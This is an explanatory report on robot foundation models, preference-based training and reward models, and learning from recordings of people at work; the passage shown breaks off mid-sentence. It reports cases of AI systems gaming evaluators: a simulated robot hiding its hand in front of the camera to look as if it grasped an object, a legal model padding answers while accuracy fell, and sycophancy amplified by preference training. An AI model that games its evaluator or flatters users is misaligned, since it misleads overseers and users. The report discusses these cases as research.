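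On tasks that need dexterity, they strengthened the effect of the labels further. At each step of flow matching, the computer works out the direction twice, with the labels (v₁) and without them (v₀). It then moves in the direction

v = v₁ + β(v₁ − v₀)

with β between 1.3 and 2.2. If the labels change one component of the direction from 1.0 to 1.2, for instance, a β of 1.7 takes it to 1.54. The robot's action is then further from the average recording and closer to the good ones.

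During training, the computer randomly left out parts of the prompt, so the model also works when an operator supplies only some of them.

With these prompts, a single π0.7 model matched earlier models that the company had trained separately to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. Nobody fine-tuned it for those jobs, but its training data contained many examples of them, including recordings of the specialised models at work. Tasks for which nobody had collected robot data are a better test, and the model could press down the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker and wipe a pair of headphones. Success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

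### Folding shirts on a different robot

Physical Intelligence had collected most of its laundry recordings on a small robot with two light arms. It then tested whether π0.7 could fold a T-shirt with two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. The training data included shirt folding on other robots and other tasks on the UR5e, but no laundry tasks on the UR5e.

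π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts. It brought the UR5e's gripper straight down, whereas operators of the small robot usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. The straight approach suits the UR5e's longer arms better. Subgoal images improved the results, probably because the image model could draw what a good grasp would look like on the new robot.

For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of the company's best operators to fold shirts with the UR5e by remote control. The operators averaged 375 hours of experience across all robots but had never done this task on this one. Each made three attempts without practice, under the same time limit. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. They scored 90.9% for progress through the task, and the model scored 85.6%.

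The model did about as well as the people in a fair test of a first attempt, but this does not show that it folds as well as an expert. The operators would probably have improved after an afternoon with the UR5e, while π0.7's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. The operators were also using remote controls on a machine that is awkward to steer. That awkwardness makes the result useful, because a company could collect demonstrations on a cheap robot that is easy to steer and use the skill on an industrial one. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports a similar result from Nvidia, in which a robot arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after demonstrations with handheld grippers alone, although the arm still needed some general movement data of its own.

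### Was the air fryer new?

The best-known test of π0.7 was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the robot, given only that instruction, did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person then coached it with one short instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato".

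After several coached attempts, the developers fine-tuned a second policy to give the instructions in place of the coach. The robot could then do the task about as well as it had with a coach. By then, the system as a whole had been trained on the air fryer. It had learned the order of the steps, though nobody had steered the robot's arms through them.

Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, recalls that an early version of the experiment succeeded 5% of the time. Her team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task, and success rose to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. A low score with one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. But the half-hour was also a kind of adaptation to the task, in which people learned to explain it better while the model's weights stayed the same.

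The developers searched at length for where the model had learned about air fryers. They found two of their own recordings in which a robot closes one, and some footage in DROID, a public collection of robot data. They describe these episodes as quite different from what their robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this, because the DROID footage shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside.

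The test has four scored parts: opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in, and closing the air fryer. Together, the recordings cover opening, inserting and closing. Picking things up is one of the most common actions in any robot dataset, so the model had examples of every part. The robot, the object and the whole sequence were new. The test is evidence that a model can apply a few scattered examples to another robot, which is impressive given how rare they were in the data. It doesn't show much about how a model would handle an appliance that never appeared in the data.

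Ai and colleagues accept that the model may mostly be "remixing" skills from other situations, and that they cannot be certain which tasks are unseen. They reply that remixing is what compositional generalisation means. They add that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of familiar parts, because either way the user can ask for the task without collecting data for it.

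That is a good answer for someone whose robot has just cooked a sweet potato, but it is less useful for predicting what the robot can do next. If success depended on that one clip of a bottle, the model might fail on a rice steamer with an unusual lid, and the owner couldn't know in advance. Shi herself says it is very hard to tell where the model's knowledge comes from or where it will fail.

Removing the air fryer clips and training the model again would settle the question directly, but this is expensive, and the developers do not report trying it. Instead, they ran a broader test, training one version without the 20% of the robot data that covered the widest range of tasks and another without a random 20%. The version without the varied data did much worse on short unseen tasks. The range of tasks in the data therefore matters more than the amount, as Lin and colleagues had found for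 rooms and objects. This fits the idea of remixing, since more varied data contains more parts to combine.

Another approach is to test the robot on a task that contradicts its training data. In the company's recordings of clearing a table, rubbish always went in the rubbish bin and dishes in the dish bin. The developers asked for the reverse. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though they had only collected data for moving it from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors on both tasks, but it needed subgoal images for the fridge task. A policy that repeated the nearest recording would have failed. These tests give clearer evidence of recombination than the air fryer task does, even though every object and movement in them was familiar.

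### What each system needs, and who tested it

The table shows what a person has to supply for a new task. The success rates are not comparable because the tasks and scoring differ.

| System | What a person supplies | Training on the task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | One recording of 3 to 12 seconds | None | 59% on ten short tasks |
| GEN-1.5 | About 50 demonstrations, five minutes in all | Ten gradient steps | 83% on short tasks |
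| S1 | One video of the whole task | None | 66% of steps, with people correcting failures |
| π0.7 | Instructions, step by step for longer tasks | None | 60% to 80% on unseen tasks or pairings of task and robot |
| GR00T 2 | No demonstration | None | 40% on 50 selected tasks |
| GR00T 2 | Five demonstrations, under three minutes in all | About 30 minutes on one graphics card | 95% on the same tasks |

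In every case, the company that built the system also chose the tasks, ran the trials and scored them. Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 mainly with its own earlier models, and Skild AI built the policy it used for comparison.

The choice of tasks can affect the results a lot. Nvidia's GR00T 2, presented in November 2026, averaged 40% with no demonstration, 71% with one and 95% with five across 50 tasks. Nvidia picked those tasks from the ones on which the model had already passed 80% after five demonstrations, Infobae reports, so all three averages leave out tasks the model could not learn quickly. The rise from 40% to 71% still shows how much one demonstration can help when the model can nearly do the task already.

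Shared tests would make such results easier to compare, and Docca reports that Nvidia has introduced new open benchmarks. General-purpose models not built for robots now have scores on some robot benchmarks too. 易 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the two-armed tasks in RoboDojo, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120. But GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds for each decision, far too slow to catch a slipping towel.

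## Improving a system with small amounts of human feedback

A robot that folds a pillowcase correctly in six attempts out of ten needs more teaching. The owner can repeatedly choose the better of two attempts and use these choices to train a reward model, instead of recording more demonstrations or correcting the robot's folds.

### Why judging can be cheaper than showing

People cannot demonstrate some tasks, but they can still judge which of two attempts looks better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of controlling a robot that has many joints and a body very unlike a person's. Raters in that study watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to choose between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that relative judgements of written work are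 also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

In many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) bases a theoretical argument about fine-tuning on this. If the rule for judging folds is simpler than the rule for folding, a network may need fewer examples to learn it. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, cites a result by Setlur and colleagues for experts who work in different ways. With n examples, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a policy that imitates the experts and 1/n for one that uses a learned judge. A hundred times as much data would cut the first shortfall by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. These rates describe large n, so they do not show which method is better with fifty examples.

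A person's choice between two attempts gives at most one bit of information, while a ten-second demonstration can contain a thousand actions. Developers therefore usually start with demonstrations and then use comparisons to refine the result.

### Turning choices into a score

The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, r. To fit it, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

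P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If two towels have the same score, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. For a gap of 1, it predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring towel, and for a gap of 2, 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every towel's score doesn't change the predictions. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

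The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the person's choice. Suppose the reward model scores a neat towel one point above a crooked one. If the person picks the neat towel, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the person picks the crooked one, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a push nearly three times as strong. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of choices were random.

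Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to raise the score, usually with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π_ref is the policy before this stage and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence, the measure that Shenfeld and colleagues used to study forgetting. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of answer for which the reward model has seen human choices.

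### The simulated backflip

Earlier researchers had trained machines on comparisons, but Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that the method could work with deep neural networks and a reasonable amount of human feedback. In their best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips, landing upright each time. It began with random movements and no demonstrations. The researchers made the comparisons themselves in under an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). They also spent two hours writing a score for backflips by hand, which produced a working but less elegant flip.

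Three processes ran at the same time: the policy practised to raise its predicted score, the computer sent a person pairs of clips to choose between, and several reward models trained on all the choices so far. The computer chose pairs for which the reward models' predictions differed, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The researchers also tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the policy, to measure how much performance the method loses. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human choices worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true score. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 choices, the policy improved substantially at most of them but never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In a driving game, the policy did better than with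 the true score because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

Feedback had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy for *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The early clips did not cover situations the policy reached later, so the reward model had no good basis for scoring those situations. Imitation has a similar problem when a policy drifts from its demonstrations.

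### Demonstrations, then comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used comparisons to improve a language model that had already learned from demonstrations. Their InstructGPT models came out of three stages:

1. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts with answers.
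2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, and the developers trained a reward model on them.
3. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on another 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for moving away from the model trained on demonstrations.

People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's input included a few examples. Another test shows the effect of the comparisons more clearly. In it, people preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a 175-billion-weight model trained only on the demonstrations.

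The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so no reward model could have predicted all their choices. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training, so the reward models predicted the choices of other contractors hired in the same way almost as accurately. The researchers caution that the model learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and themselves, rather than those of people in general.

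### Skipping the reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is complicated and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the policy directly on the comparisons, called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the fact that the policy with the best possible balance of score and penalty is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

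where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation can be turned round to give the score:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and both have the same Z(x), so it cancels. That leaves a loss that contains only the policy's own probabilities:

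L(w) = −E log s( β log [π_w(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π_w(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

Here y₊ is the answer the person chose, y₋ is the one they rejected, and s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each gradient step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

With β = 0.1, a score gap of 1 requires the chosen answer to become about 22,000 times as likely relative to the rejected one. If the chosen answer has 100 tokens, making each about 10% more likely is enough. In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or beat the usual reinforcement learning method at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues.

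DPO is much simpler than training a separate reward model, but a separate model still has advantages. It can score new answers during training without more human feedback. A policy trained with DPO can also score answers, but often less accurately than a dedicated reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) discusses the reasons for this difference.

### How few comparisons are enough

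The backflip needed 900 choices, but language needs more because it covers many more situations. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that language reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. More recently, researchers have reduced the number needed by asking better questions.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-weight model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. For each pair of answers, 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which one a person would prefer, and the system asked about the pair on which their predictions varied most. A person's choice between "positive" and "Neutral" shows which label they consider correct, while a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." provides almost no information. The system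 updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched a standard one that used 200,000 choices collected before training. The researchers project that a million choices would be as effective as a billion used the standard way, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report a smaller reduction in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, with comparable or better results from as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

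Extra comparisons also bring rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the number's logarithm. On that curve, going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 gives about 41% of the whole improvement between 600 and 300,000, which helps a firm with a small budget. The curve is so flat that even a modest improvement in quality is equivalent to a huge number of extra comparisons, which makes the projected thousandfold saving less surprising.

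Asghari's and Aouad's teams both used a large reward model in place of people. Real people may be less efficient teachers. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human choices ranged from half as useful as choices generated from the true score to equally useful, except in one task where they were more useful.

### Letting a model do the judging

A developer can also write a rubric and have a language model make the comparisons, so people supply a page of instructions instead of thousands of choices. The wording of the rubric can then affect how the trained model behaves. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for rubrics that might reward a model for agreeing with users when it should correct them. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to have this effect. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement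 learning, a 3-billion-weight model trained on rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics that played them down. Randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. The effect is small, and the researchers chose values they expected to produce it, but a firm that asks the judging model to reward "supportive" replies could produce it by accident.

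*RLSR* (2025) describes a model that judges its own attempts. This can work if the model has tools when it judges an answer that it lacks when it writes one. For example, if it can run code while judging, it may be able to check a mathematical answer by trying every possibility.

### When a higher score means worse work

A reward model only estimates what people want, and reinforcement learning exploits its errors. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will learn to write needlessly long answers. The predicted score keeps rising while the true quality falls, a problem called overoptimisation.

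Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements. Gao and colleagues instead let a reward model with 6 billion weights stand in for people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised policies against those. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold reward followed

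R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and R = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, and at d = a/b the policy is no better than before training. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. The usual penalty for moving away from the original policy did not improve the best gold reward at a given divergence, and had the same effect as stopping early, though this may depend on the settings.

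Random errors in the reward model would do less damage. If its score were the true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, choosing the highest-scoring answer would still improve the work, but by less than the score suggests. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a judge whose scores correlated 0.5 with true quality gave about half the improvement of a perfect judge, even when choosing among 4,096 answers. The decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments therefore probably comes from systematic errors on unfamiliar answers, such as very long ones.

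*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on an imperfect score and measured real accuracy instead of using a gold model. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the score rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, answers were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points.

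DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits it too. But optimizing an imperfect score does not always make a system worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score can be too high or too low by the same amount for every answer and still rank them all correctly, and cites work in which imperfect scores led to steady improvement under some conditions.

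One remedy is to stop training when the policy reaches a set limit on divergence. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests letting this limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of training into k rounds adds b d ln k to the gold reward. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also notes that the gains diminish with each round.

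### Pleasing and misleading the evaluator

Even a perfect model of people's choices would reproduce their mistakes. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. It appeared to be holding the object, and raters approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth.

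With language models, the best-known example is flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. A small bias among raters can be enough to cause this. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. If the original model gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, and agrees 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how biased comparisons lead to a biased score and then to a more biased policy, and proposes a correction during training that prevents agreement from increasing.

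It is less clear how strongly raters favor agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices and found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Often the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in votes from an open website, while raters in a collection designed to include diverse values slightly favored the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points. Who the raters are and what they are asked to do seem to matter more than any general human preference for flattery.

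Sycophancy can also arise without preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models with only pretraining already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and more weight if it supposedly came from a professor. They mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, but every version with further training gave in more often, including those fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

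### Work that people cannot judge

A manager can see at a glance that an invoice is in the wrong folder, but cannot tell from a quick read whether a 200-page audit missed something. A manager comparing two such audits will therefore reward the one that looks more thorough. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this problem, because their gold reward is correct by definition. Asghari and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models' answers become more complex.

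One proposal is to have AI help with the judging, for instance by giving a reason why one answer is better, which a person then checks. In a related proposal, two models debate and a person decides which one won. Both rely on a flaw being easier to confirm than to find. A person who would not have noticed a missing payment on page 140 can confirm it once the AI points to the page.

People don't have to judge answers that a computer can check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that a good check must be accurate, take few resources to run, and be hard to exploit even for a model trained to exploit it, and that such checks exist only in formal areas such as proofs, running programs and the rules of games. A model can also use these checks to practise without human judgement. Software can check only part of much office work. For example, it can confirm that the lines of an invoice add up to its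 total, but someone still has to know whether the goods arrived.

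## Learning from recordings of people at work

Behaviour cloning needs pairs of observations and actions, but most footage of people working contains only the observations. A screen recording of a clerk filing invoices shows windows opening and a pointer moving, but not which keys the clerk pressed. Recording the actions as well is expensive. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team needed six months and over $32,000 to label 22,000 computer tasks. The web already has huge numbers of videos of people doing similar things, so researchers have looked for ways to infer the actions from the footage.

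### Working out the missing actions

The usual method is inverse dynamics, in which a small model infers an action from the situations before and after it. If one frame shows an invoice in the inbox and the next shows it in the March folder, the clerk must have moved it there. Predicting that move from the first frame alone is much harder, because it requires knowing how the clerk files invoices.

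At OpenAI, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, applied this to Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools from them:

1. Contractors played for 1,962 hours while software logged their key presses and mouse movements.
2. The researchers trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings. It infers the action at time t from the whole clip, including later frames: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T).
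3. They collected 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, kept about 70,000 hours of clean footage, and had the model label every frame with an inferred action âₜ.
4. They trained a policy on the labelled footage by ordinary behaviour cloning.

The loss in the last step is

L(w) = −Σₜ log π_w(âₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The policy's observations stop at time t, because in use the later frames don't exist yet.

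The inverse model predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well. About 100 hours of labelled play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough, since training the inverse model on more did not improve the cloned policies.

The cloned policy could chop down trees, which a machine that starts with random actions almost never manages, because collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. It could also cut the logs into planks and build crafting tables, which players need for most tools, but it built only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After fine-tuning on recordings of contractors building simple houses, it could make stone tools. The best policy was instead fine-tuned on web videos of players starting out in a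 new world, then trained with reinforcement learning. It made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for skilled people, and an iron pickaxe in over 80%, compared with 57% for people. The same reinforcement learning without the video pretraining earned almost no reward.

The cloned policy learned moves from the footage, but not how to choose among goals. Nobody could direct it to get a particular item, and Baker and colleagues had to write by hand the list of rewards leading to the diamond pickaxe.

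### Tutorials and screen recordings

Office software suits inverse dynamics because most actions change the screen in a recognisable way. Song and colleagues used a program instead of contractors to collect training data. The program browsed web pages, clicking, scrolling and typing, and stored over 600,000 examples of a screen, an action and the screen that followed. They trained an inverse dynamics model on these examples and used it to label the actions in 53,125 tutorial videos covering 69 applications.

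The model identified 91.7% of actions correctly, including where the person clicked or what they typed. If errors were independent, it would label a 20-step task without a mistake only 18% of the time. The test used web pages like those in training, so accuracy on videos of desktop software may be lower. Scattered mistakes do limited harm when a policy trains on many videos, but less accurate labels can make the policy worse. Labels from an older method, which was 72.3% accurate, lowered one agent's score on the OSWorld benchmark of computer tasks from 27.3% to 23.8%, while the new model's labels for the same videos raised it from 27.3% to 31.1%.

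Song and colleagues also put labelled tutorials in the input of general-purpose models, without any training. The table gives success rates on OSWorld.

| Added to the model's input | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Video frames | 18.4% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Frames and inferred actions | 20.1% | 23.0% | 44.4% |
| Frames, inferred actions and written reasons | 22.0% | 24.3% | 45.5% |

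Frames alone did not help these models, unlike Skild AI's S1, which was trained to follow a video. Adding reasons written by another language model helped slightly more than adding the actions. The benchmark has 369 tasks, so a gain of one percentage point is only about four more tasks. All three models are also much weaker than current ones, which may have less to learn from a tutorial.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to turn 39,000 tutorials into 1.52 million steps. A small model trained on these steps and then on human demonstrations succeeded at 15.8% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 9.3% when trained on the demonstrations alone.

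Standard Intelligence has since collected 11 million hours of screen recordings, over 150 times as much video as Baker and colleagues used. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, which the company trained on part of this collection, again using an inverse dynamics model to supply the actions. The company reports that FDM-1 can explore complex websites, carry out sequences of steps in engineering design software and drive a real car.

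Some actions leave no trace on the screen. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes a freely available labeller that recovers the actions "visually implied by the frames". When the clerk copies an account number with a keyboard shortcut, the screen may not change until they paste it, perhaps a minute later in another window. The labeller works from ten screenshots covering about two seconds, so it would probably miss the copying.

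### Meta's recordings of its own staff

An employer can avoid the labelling problem by logging the actions directly. In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US staff's work computers to record mouse movements, click locations and keystrokes, and to take periodic screenshots. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* reports that the tool, the Model Capability Initiative, ran on an approved list of programs and sites, including Gmail. Meta explained that its models were still poor at choosing from dropdown menus, using keyboard shortcuts and moving between windows. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described the wider aim as a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

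When staff asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that they could not on a work laptop. Staff worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and let some request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026).

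Later that month Meta halted the programme because sensitive data from it had become accessible across the company. The data included private conversations and information about people's performance, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Bosworth said that a researcher had put the data in the wrong place and that nobody had broken in from outside.

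The programme was still suspended in mid-September, when Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition to scrap it. Meta said it had not cancelled the programme permanently and indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. Meta had not disclosed whether it had trained any models on the recordings.

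Bosworth also gave a technical reason for loosening the rules, quoted in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. He said the programme was collecting too much of the same thing, and that a high volume of similar examples "gets collapsed into one example, basically". This is plausible, though it was a convenient explanation after weeks of protest. Lin and colleagues found the same with robots, which gained far more from new rooms and objects than from repeated demonstrations. Recordings of ten thousand engineers choosing from the same dropdown menu would add little to recordings of the first hundred.

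### Cameras on the factory floor

Robot developers want millions of hours of video filmed from the worker's viewpoint, which the industry calls egocentric data. India has become a centre for collecting it, partly because wages are low. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in the southern city of Karur where men hand out head-mounted cameras and smart glasses to the workers. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons there for $90 a month, had worn a camera three times before an NPR reporter told her what it was for. Her colleague Kannagi Periyasaamy knows the purpose and gets about $2.60 an hour for recording. She has been recording for three months and expects a robot to take over her job one day.

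Factory owners may have their own reasons to allow recording. Dar, in *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs*, relays a report that some collectors offer factories an analysis of their workers' productivity in exchange for the footage. This would benefit the factory even if no robot learned anything, and it makes refusing harder for workers.

Other recordings are staged. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to train AI robots how to act human* (2025) describes how staff at Objectways, a data company also in Karur, folded hand towels hundreds of times with cameras on their foreheads. Most of them were engineers with little practice at folding. Each person had to pick up the towel with the right hand, shake it straight with both hands, fold it three times and put it in the left corner of the desk. Anyone who missed a step or took more than a minute had to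 start again, and the team sometimes deleted 150 to 200 videos because of small errors.

A strict script gives the policy one consistent style to copy, which helped in the robomimic study. But deleting every flawed attempt also removes the examples of recovery that a policy needs, as Pomerleau found with his van. Footage of Kirubakaran's normal working day would show how an experienced worker deals with dropped aprons and jammed wrapping.

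### Hands, grippers and force

A computer agent can exactly repeat a recorded click, but a robot often cannot repeat a person's movement because its arm is slower or its gripper has two fingers instead of five. Objectways reduces this difference by having some of its staff hold robot-style claws while they screw lids on and off bottles.

Even with a matching gripper, the recording contains no motor commands, and the person may move in ways the robot can't. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, deal with both problems. Their robot first follows random paths while the computer records its positions and commands. From this data they train an inverse model, which infers the command that takes the robot from one position to the next, and a forward model, which predicts where a command will take it. A person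 then demonstrates the task with a handheld gripper. For each step, the inverse model infers a command, and the forward model predicts where the robot would actually end up. For each coordinate of the gripper's pose, the feasibility of the step is

f = exp(−|p̃ − p| / σ)

where p is where the person moved the gripper, p̃ is where the robot would get to, and σ sets how strict the test is. With σ at 1 cm, a step the robot can match exactly scores 1. If the person moves 5 cm and the robot can manage only 2 cm in that time, the score is e⁻³, or 0.05.

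The handle vibrates during the demonstration when the motion exceeds the robot's limits, and afterwards the demonstrator sees the infeasible parts in a different colour. Training also gives infeasible motions less influence. In tests with 15 people and two tasks, performance was more than three times as high as without the feedback. The method requires the demonstrator to adapt to the robot while recording, so it cannot correct existing factory video.

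Video also leaves out force. An Objectways employee told NPR that many people in India eat from stainless steel plates, which a robot can grip hard or even drop without harm, but the same pressure would smash the ceramic plates common in American homes. A light grip and a hard grip on a steel plate look the same on camera. According to Dar, companies in the sector say their recordings help robots learn grip pressure. But a camera captures pressure only through its visible effects, such as a dent in a cushion. Measuring the force itself requires a sensor in a glove or gripper.

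### Reasons and rejected options

Inverse dynamics recovers what someone did, but not why. Lu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 write a short thought before each action, such as a plan to scroll down until a button comes into view. GPT-5 received the action, the screens before and after it, and a transcript of anything the presenter had said within a minute of it. When a presenter explains each step aloud, the thought may capture their actual reason. When a clerk works in silence, GPT-5 has only the action and the screens, so it makes up a plausible reason based partly on what happened next.

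Footage also omits the options a person considered and rejected. Suppose the clerk thinks about paying an invoice early to get a discount but decides to keep the cash until the end of the month. The recording looks the same as it would if the clerk had never noticed the discount. Comparisons of two attempts are more informative here because they include both the rejected attempt and the chosen one.

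### A phone call the camera misses

Suppose some invoices reach the clerk without a delivery note. The clerk phones the warehouse each time, approves the invoice if the goods have arrived and holds it if they haven't. The goods have arrived in 70% of cases. A program records the screen, the clicks and the typing, but not the call. The screen looks the same whether or not the goods have arrived.

Let z be the warehouse's answer. The clerk follows a rule π*(a | o, z), but the recordings contain only o and a. The most that a policy can learn from them is the average over the possible answers:

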